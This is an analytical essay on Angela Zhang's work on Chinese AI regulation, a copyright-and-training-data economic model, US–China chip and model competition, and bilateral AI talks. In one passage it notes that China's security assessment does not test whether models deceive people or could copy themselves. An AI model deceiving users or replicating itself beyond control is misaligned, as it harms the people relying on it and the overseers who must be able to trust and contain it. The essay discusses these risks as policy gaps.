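Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, counted 238 large language models in China in January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. Zhang cites this as evidence of a gap in oversight, since companies can develop and use models internally without a licence. But some of the unapproved models may have been waiting for a licence, which would suggest slow approval rather than lax oversight.

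Zhang's evidence from the courts is a November 2023 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court. A man surnamed Li had made an image with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and sued someone who used the image without permission. The court held that copyright protected the image because Li's choice of prompts and settings was original and the AI was only a tool, like a camera. The US Copyright Office and American courts have generally refused such protection. The presiding judge said in an interview that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI creatively and so help the technology develop.

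Zhang (2023), in *China's short-sighted AI regulation*, described the ruling as part of a wider Chinese effort to overtake the United States in AI. The judge's interview supports this view, although the court's reasoning about human creativity would also make sense without industrial policy. A court in Changshu reached a similar decision in 2025, but two lower-court rulings are weak evidence of how Chinese judges in general treat AI companies.

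### The copyright model

Zhang thought the ruling might eventually harm the industry it was meant to help. If AI images get as much protection as human ones, fewer people may make their own, and AI companies need human work to train on. Good Chinese text was already scarce. Only 1.5% of websites are in Chinese, against 56% in English, and Alibaba and Tencent restrict access to much of the content on their platforms.

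S. Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School, and Zhang turned this concern into an economic model in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024). In the model, a regulator sets two values. The first, f, is the amount an AI company must pay for each work it trains on. If f is 0, training is free, as it would be if the law treated it as "fair use". The second, φ, is the protection that AI-generated work receives as a share of what human work receives. If φ is 1, the law protects both equally.

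Each creator has a skill x between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a work made without AI turns out well. A good work earns β and any work costs c<sub>H</sub> to make, so the expected payoff is βx − c<sub>H</sub>. With AI, the chance of a good work depends partly on the quality of the AI model, X, and the payoff is

φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c<sub>A</sub> − p

Here λ is the share of the result that depends on the AI, p is the price of the AI service, and c<sub>A</sub> is the creator's own cost, which is lower than c<sub>H</sub>. The most skilled creators work without AI, those in the middle use it, and the least skilled may produce nothing. As the AI gets better or cheaper, more people use it.

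The AI company can improve its product for a second period by training on human work. If it has plenty of older material, letting it train for free gives the highest model quality, second-period creator income and total welfare, because a payment would only make improvement more expensive.

If the older material has run out, the AI can improve only by learning from what people make without it in the first period. Paying for training then also encourages people to make such work. With the values Yang and Zhang use in their examples (β = 0.6, c<sub>H</sub> = 0.3, c<sub>A</sub> = 0.05, λ = 0.6, X = 0.4, and an AI service that is free in the first period), creators with a skill above about 0.74 work without AI when φ is 0.6 and training is free. When φ rises to 1, none do, and the company has nothing new to train on. A payment of 0.1 for each good work would lead the top 14% to work without AI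 again, as long as the company bought everything they made. If the payment is too high, however, the company stops buying and the incentive disappears. In their simulations, a moderate payment works best.

When data is scarce, the rules on paying for training data therefore have to fit with the rules on protecting AI-generated work. In the model, letting companies train for free while also giving AI-generated work generous protection slows AI development under these conditions. A country that allows free training should give AI-generated work little protection, and Yang and Zhang suggest that this may apply to the United States. China's courts have begun to protect AI-generated work, while its regulators have not settled whether companies must pay for training data.

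This conclusion depends on human work being better training material than AI output. Yang and Zhang assume that only human work improves a model, though they say the main results hold as long as it is more useful. They also leave out what companies learn from user feedback. The more a company can improve its AI without creators' work, the weaker this argument for paying them.

### Courts or a single statute?

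Yang and Zhang (2024) compared Europe's approach with America's in *Common law key to regulating generative AI*, an op-ed on the same research. The EU's AI Act applies to companies in every industry and makes developers disclose the copyrighted material they train on. In the United States, judges decide disputes one at a time. Yang and Zhang preferred the American approach because a court could treat video generation, where unused training data is plentiful, differently from text generation, where it is not.

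The model supports the case for flexibility but does not show that courts are the best way to achieve it. Its single regulator sets both policies at the start, and it does not compare judges with legislators or agencies. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that lawsuits are expensive and can last for years. Courts also usually act after someone has been harmed, and Zhang considers that kind of delay the main danger of China's approach.

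### The risk of acting too late

Zhang expects Chinese leaders to respond forcefully once an AI danger is obvious, because failing to do so would damage their legitimacy. But many of the risks are uncertain, and if bad news reaches the leaders as slowly as her dynamic pyramid model implies, they may act too late to reverse the damage. She cites the 2021 energy shortages and the property market as earlier cases of delayed responses.

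The design of the rules adds to the risk because the security assessment concentrates on content, so a service can pass without anyone testing whether the model deceives people or could copy itself. Zhang noted in early 2024 that some leading Chinese models had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. She also worried about fraud, which was already widespread online. In the Taipei Times, she warned that shielding large companies from liability could entrench their dominance and eventually slow innovation. She recommends more cooperation with China on AI safety, which she thinks US export controls make harder.

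China's leaders have since learned of some of the risks without a disaster. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi warned a Politburo study session of unprecedented risks from AI, and that sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. This weakens the claim that leaders will learn of the danger too late. It does less to answer Zhang's worry about slow action, because the companies' commitments don't replace binding rules.

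### Three other readings

Critics whom Zhang cites, including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, thought the regulations might hinder Chinese innovation. Censorship does create work for developers, and a joke in the industry was that they had to teach machines "how not to speak". Companies that train on uncensored foreign data have to do more to stop their models from discussing forbidden subjects, and CAC teams have audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions. Singer and Sheehan describe the technical standards that followed the Interim Measures as clearer but "still highly burdensome".

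Zhang replies that large companies can afford to comply and that many small ones fall outside the rules' limited scope. DeepSeek's success is evidence against the idea that regulation would keep China from the frontier, but it does not show that the burden was small. Zhang's description of a "relatively more relaxed" environment is therefore easier to defend on copyright and liability than on political speech, where China is much stricter than the United States or Europe.

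Sheehan (2023) sees the rules as some of the earliest and most detailed in the world, and sees lessons for other regulators in how China regulates one application at a time and builds on its existing tools. The CAC created its filing system for recommendation algorithms and adapted it for generative AI after its officials had learned what information was useful to collect. This is compatible with Zhang's argument, since another government could copy the filing system to check for fraud or discrimination, even if the CAC has mainly used it to control content.

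In a 2025 Carnegie study that competes more directly with Zhang's explanation, Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy depends on economic growth and the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology. From 2017 to early 2020, leaders thought China was behind and regulated lightly. They then felt strong enough to tighten control, until ChatGPT and the economic slump made them loosen it again. DeepSeek restored their confidence in early 2025, which favors tighter control, but the economy remained weak, which favors looser control.

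The state's many roles in the AI industry cannot alone explain these changes, because the state was already an investor and a customer during the crackdown. Zhang's other reasons, the slump and the rivalry with Washington, fit the Carnegie account well. Singer and Sheehan also predict that leniency will fade when both growth and confidence are high. But their theory rests on only four periods, and the first fits awkwardly because regulation stayed light while the economy grew by about 6.5% a year.

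They also suggest that the CAC could have been lenient without having lost a political fight, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. The CAC may also have become more confident that companies can control their models. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with it in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

### New protections in 2025 and 2026

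Zhang's judgement that the rules do very little to protect the public was largely fair to the Interim Measures but fits the later rules less well. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Labels can protect people from deception and also help the authorities trace content. Singer and Sheehan treat them as part of a move towards tighter state control.

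The rules on AI companions are a stronger counterexample. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links them to concerns about manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people. Earlier regulations had hardly addressed these concerns. A University of Cologne blog notes that emotional dependence is now a separate risk category. Providers may not generate content that encourages minors to behave unsafely or provokes extreme emotional reactions in them, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

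These are protections for users, which political control does not explain. But the NDRC and MIIT, which promote industry, also signed the measures. MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) quotes their approach as "prudent and inclusive", which recalls the "tolerant and cautious" language that once favoured the internet platforms. The measures took effect only on 15 July 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly the agencies will enforce them.

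Ethics review has also become more demanding since 2024, when Zhang criticised it as undeveloped and dependent on self-regulation. Under measures issued in March 2026, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and carry out reviews, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. The new measures could cover research and business uses that the Interim Measures leave out, although organisations still do much of the reviewing themselves.

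A general AI law could close more of the gaps. The State Council included one in its 2023 legislative plan, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model draft that August. Zhang expected the process to take years. Singer and Sheehan reported that by July 2025 the government had delayed the law and was amending its existing rules step by step.

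## US–China AI competition and the "platform state", 2025–2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an AI model roughly as good as the best American models of mid-2024. The final training run of an earlier model, V3, had cost only about $5.6 million. A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. Zhang, who had written mainly about what the Chinese state did to its technology companies, now turned to how those companies, with the state's help, compete with American ones.

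### DeepSeek and the export controls

In an early 2025 op-ed for Project Syndicate, Zhang argued that DeepSeek was a start-up challenging an oligopoly, and that commentators missed the point when they compared its R1 model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Cheaper training methods were no secret, since American researchers had published some of them and DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war in China in May 2024. But American AI profits came from chips and cloud computing. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI processors, and Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all held stakes in companies that develop models. In Zhang's view, the three had little reason to reduce the computing power AI needs. Chinese developers had to economise because US export controls stopped them from buying the best chips.

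Zhang accepts that chips are China's main bottleneck, so US export controls do slow it down, but she objects to their longer-term effect. In *China's Tech Tightrope*, an early 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said the controls had aligned private companies' interests with the state's, since a company that cannot buy foreign chips has to help develop Chinese ones. She added that US espionage investigations had driven many scientists of Chinese origin back to China. She predicted that China would surprise the world with a chip breakthrough within a few years, and that the tech war would then end because Washington would have no important obstacle left to impose.

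*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Zhang's argument about efficiency and calls it "deeply flawed". According to the study, American and Chinese companies were all pursuing efficiency before the export controls began, and the American ones used the savings to train better models. Without the controls, China might have been further ahead. Nvidia also could not make enough chips to meet demand, so those that China did not get went to other buyers, mostly in the United States.

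DeepSeek is also an imperfect test of US export controls, because it trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had modified to comply with the first limits of October 2022. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until Washington tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were the company's real problem, and that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

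CSIS's objections to Zhang's account of the past are convincing. American companies were more interested in efficiency than she allows, and she does not estimate what China would have achieved with unrestricted chips. The objections are less convincing against her prediction about self-sufficiency. CSIS thinks the controls can at best slow China. It reports that the founder of Huawei told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in trying to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, also question whether the controls will work in the long term. But the breakthrough Zhang predicted is difficult. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and the head of ASML, the only company that makes them, expects the ban to leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

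### Content to be second

LSE's *The US-China AI race with Professor Angela Zhang* (2025) introduced another of her ideas, that China may be content to be a "close second". Her later articles suggest this is because, if most of the money and power from AI comes from using it throughout the economy, a country can do well with models slightly behind the best, as long as they are cheap and widely available. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), congressional testimony published by Brookings, supports this account of Beijing's aims. It describes Chinese policymakers as wanting a general-purpose technology to improve many industries, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

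The strategy depends on China remaining a close second. Zhang and her co-author Yang concede that the United States may well keep its lead if AGI is the ultimate prize and brings outsize rewards to whoever develops it first.

### Overcapacity and the data flywheel

Zhang thinks China's best chance is in physical AI, which acts through machines such as cars, drones and robots. Her argument in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (Zhang, 2026) starts from industrial overcapacity, which economists usually consider a weakness. Chinese officials have long earned promotion by meeting investment and output targets, with little attention to profit. State banks keep lending, and each province supports its own champions in the same favoured industries. The result is too many factories, fierce competition and very low prices.

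Low prices put more machines into use. The machines record what happens around them, and developers use the data to improve the AI that runs the machines. Better machines attract more buyers, who generate more data, in a loop Zhang calls a data flywheel. More than 60% of electric cars sold in China, for example, come with driver-assistance features, often at no extra cost. Each assisted journey can produce data on what the sensors detected, how the driver reacted and where the system failed.

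Zhang finds the same pattern in drones and factory robots. At least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones, and DJI, the largest drone maker, has cut prices by more than 20% in its Chinese online stores. The delivery company Meituan has delivered over 600,000 orders by drone. Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total. The government is also building infrastructure before private demand exists, such as roads with cameras and roadside units that communicate with cars.

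These figures show that China has many machines, but not how much the machines' data has improved Chinese AI. A factory robot that repeats one weld all day may produce little data worth learning from. Overcapacity could even slow the flywheel, because dozens of competing manufacturers each hold a small part of the data. For the flywheel to work nationally, these manufacturers have to share their data or collect it in compatible forms, and in Zhang's account, getting them to do so is one of the state's jobs.

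### Grow, govern and guard

*The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (2026), which Zhang wrote with Yang, compares the Chinese government to a platform company. Airbnb attracts hosts and guests, sets the rules and benefits as the whole system grows, without owning the homes on its site. Similarly, most of China's leading companies in electric cars, batteries, solar power and AI are private. The state sets a direction, opens test zones, buys early products and coordinates standards, and the companies then compete. Yang and Zhang argue that individual companies' profits matter less to the state than cheap products and strong supply chains. Many Chinese solar companies are struggling, for instance, yet China controls more than 80% of the solar supply chain.

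In The Innovator's *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, she divides the strategy into three stages, "grow, govern, and guard".

The state creates demand for industries it wants to grow. Few buyers yet know what a humanoid robot is good for, so local governments become the first customers and guarantee purchases. Robots have directed traffic in Shenzhen, and people can try or lease them at government-backed "6S shops", which Zhang compares to car dealerships. Cities earlier promoted electric cars with free parking, access to busy roads and organised test drives.

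Governing means setting rules that let companies work together. The authorities brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to write common standards for humanoid robots. According to SCSP's *The Robotics Data Gap* (2026), MIIT released the first national set of standards by March 2026, covering areas from data formats to safety. China also opened more than 40 state-backed robot training centres in 2025. These measures are the best answer to scattered data, although a common format does not oblige rivals to share what they collect.

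Once an industry is strong, the state guards it by limiting what leaves the country:

- **Data:** Rules finalised in early 2026 restrict transfers of car data abroad. Yang and Zhang link them to delays in Tesla's launch of its driver-assistance system in China.
- **Talent:** The government reportedly holds the passports of leading AI researchers.
- **Capital:** New start-ups no longer plan to list in the United States. Officials also worry about "Singapore washing", in which a Chinese company moves abroad to sell to Western customers.

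The guard stage conflicts with the part of Chinese AI strategy that relies on open-weight models. DeepSeek and many of its rivals release these models for anyone to download, so the state cannot recall them. Zhang explains that open models spread Chinese technology and increase demand for the hardware that runs them. A government that wanted to protect its lead in models would find it harder to decide whether to allow open releases than one trying to catch up.

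Controlling technology exports can also give Beijing leverage abroad. In September 2025, American and Chinese negotiators in Madrid agreed on a framework for TikTok's future in the United States, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). Zhang (2025), in *A TikTok deal China will love*, argued that the apparent American victory could benefit China in the long run. Oracle would control US users' data, but ByteDance would license the recommendation algorithm and could supply its updates. Because China regulates exports of such technology, Beijing could use those updates as a bargaining tool. Fedasiuk (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Lose-Lose Diplomacy*, also thought the deal left the most serious threat unresolved. Zhang was particularly concerned about continued dependence on ByteDance's algorithm, which could persist even if Beijing never changed what Americans see.

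### A small stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in 2026, gave Zhang a test of the platform idea. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested alongside private investors, and she puts its stake at under 0.3%. According to MEXC, the fund reportedly invested about 1 billion yuan, compared with around 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and for at least five years, while the state fund invested directly and got a vote. Techmeme's *China's National AI Industry Investment Fund gained voting rights in DeepSeek* summarises a Bloomberg report that also describes the fund's voting rights, and puts the round at $7.4 billion, so the state supplied only about 2% of the money.

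DeepSeek hardly needed the state's 2%. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, Zhang (2026) infers the investment's purpose from the fund's origins. The fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, whose mission was to reduce dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek's models are free to download and widely used. If they run well on Huawei's chips, more developers will buy those chips, and Huawei can lower its costs as it learns from producing more of them. Zhang thinks Chinese battery makers followed this path after subsidy rules favoured electric cars with domestic batteries. Within about five years, their costs fell below those of Japanese and Korean rivals.

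On this reading, the fund wants to know what DeepSeek is doing and to nudge it towards Chinese hardware. Alibaba does something similar when it invests in AI start-ups partly with credits for its own cloud service. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Meituan has trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

The interpretation fits the unusual terms, but DeepSeek was already working with Huawei before the investment, and US export controls had given it a strong reason to. The fund votes on less than 0.3% of the company, which is too little to decide anything alone. Any influence must come from access to information and from DeepSeek's wish to stay on good terms with the government, a wish it would have had anyway. Zhang acknowledges that very little is public about what the fund does with its position.

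Her view of state investment has also changed. In early 2025 she told The Cognitive Revolution that almost anything the Chinese government touched did badly, and cited corruption in the semiconductor industry. By June 2026 she was warning Americans not to dismiss such investment as inefficient. She also argued that if Washington bought stakes in OpenAI or other labs, it might hesitate to regulate them. She had made much the same point about Beijing in her work on China's AI rules, and the DeepSeek stake does not undermine it.

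WireScreen (2026), a report on the ownership of Chinese AI companies, mostly supports the claim that the state is not the main owner. The founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, holds 51.8% of its Beijing company. But WireScreen also traced 18.1% of that company to eighteen government bodies, some through several layers of ownership. "Asset-light", Zhang's term for the state's approach, therefore describes control better than the amount of public money involved.

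### Why the model is hard to copy

Zhang does not think other countries can simply adopt this strategy, because it depends on what she calls state capacity, which she divides into three parts. The first is coordination within the bureaucracy, which lets China concentrate regulatory power quickly. The second is low institutional resistance. Local opposition has suspended data centre projects in many American cities, while China can go ahead with a $300 billion network of linked data centres. The third is control of resources, including land, finance and information. A country also needs a large market in which many local governments can try different approaches. A former manager of an industrial park in Vietnam told her that his government could act quickly but lacked this scale.

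The first part is difficult to reconcile with her two books, which describe feuding ministries and poorly informed leaders. A platform company can see almost everything that happens on its site, but China's leaders cannot see the country that well. Both accounts could be true if coordination works well when leaders are promoting an industry but badly when they need to hear that something has gone wrong. The platform state would then be good at growing industries but slow to notice when it should stop supporting one.

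Price wars are a current example. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and its largest rivals followed within days. War on the Rocks describes Beijing as struggling to impose order on some 5,100 AI companies, whose competition its own policies helped create. Zhang would reply that the state deliberately allows this competition and accepts the bankruptcies it causes. But Beijing has also tried to curb "excessive competition", which suggests that it has gone further than Beijing wanted.

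### Can China lead?

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, consider overcapacity a serious weakness. They argue that industrial revolutions need a long series of innovations and enough demand to pay for them, and that they have occurred only in advanced capitalist democracies. In their view, high American wages make automation worth buying throughout the economy, while China has weak demand, high unemployment and falling prices, which automation does not fix. They also put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, and argue that censorship and bureaucratic barriers reduce the quality of Chinese data.

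Zhang accepts much of this diagnosis but disagrees with Guo and Xu about whether cheap machines can make up for customers having little money. Low prices do create buyers, as the spread of electric cars shows, but companies that sell at a loss eventually need someone to cover their losses. If local governments and state banks cover them, the flywheel depends on public debt, which Guo and Xu already consider a severe burden. Their historical argument is less persuasive, because it rests on a few cases and would also have implied that China had little chance of dominating solar panels or batteries.

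Those successes may not carry over to AI. In an interview published by EIG (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguished electric cars, which have essentially one use, from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI. A government can help a car industry with parking rules and subsidies, but getting hospitals, law firms and small factories to reorganise their work around AI is a different task. China's experience with cars is weak evidence of how well it will do this.

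China has stayed close to the US in AI models, at least. Using general benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

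American officials attribute the narrow gap to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is a simpler explanation than a platform state. CSIS noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's early models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

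If the official is right, Zhang's account of Chinese efficiency under pressure explains less than she thinks. But Western researchers have reproduced some of DeepSeek's technical advances, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. Distillation fits her idea of a close second fairly well, because it lets companies follow a leader cheaply but is a poor way to overtake one. American companies could make it harder by restricting access to their models. It also does little for robots and cars, which need data from the physical world.

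### Mythos and the case for talks

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reportedly hailed it as a way to stay ahead of China. Yang and Zhang replied in an op-ed that month that being first does not necessarily make Americans safe.

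They begin by arguing that attackers have an advantage, using the war between the United States and Iran as an example. Iran could not match American forces, but it needed only one weak point, the Strait of Hormuz, to disrupt the world economy. Its cheap drones also used up missiles that cost millions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a defender likewise has to find every flaw because a hacker needs only one. Even a weaker Chinese or Russian model might find flaws that Mythos had missed. AI can launch an attack immediately, but people have to approve, pay for and install the repairs, which can take months or years in a large company.

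A US lead in AI would not protect Americans from damage elsewhere. If a cyberattack shut down China's energy system, factories would close as they did during Covid-19, and the rest of the world would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts. Yang and Zhang call this danger "mutual assured economic disruption" and conclude that both governments have good reason to negotiate.

The comparison with Iran is limited because a software flaw, unlike a strait, can be repaired. Defenders who get a powerful model first can fix the flaws it finds, though how much that helps depends on how long their lead lasts. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would have six or seven months before open-weight models caught up. That is enough time for a well-run company but too little for many of the old systems that Yang and Zhang have in mind.

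Chinese officials had their own reasons to talk, partly because they feared that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its networks exposed, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Asked which guardrails, Trump said "standard" ones. Days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

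The two sides made more definite plans during Xi's visit to Washington in September. They agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The announced purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which commits neither country to limit what it builds.

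In early 2025, Zhang told The Cognitive Revolution that the biggest obstacle to cooperation was the lack of a disaster that was survivable but serious enough to frighten politicians. The US and Chinese governments have since started talking without such a disaster, after a demonstration of a new model's capabilities. They have not yet accepted the kind of burdensome restrictions that she thought would require one.
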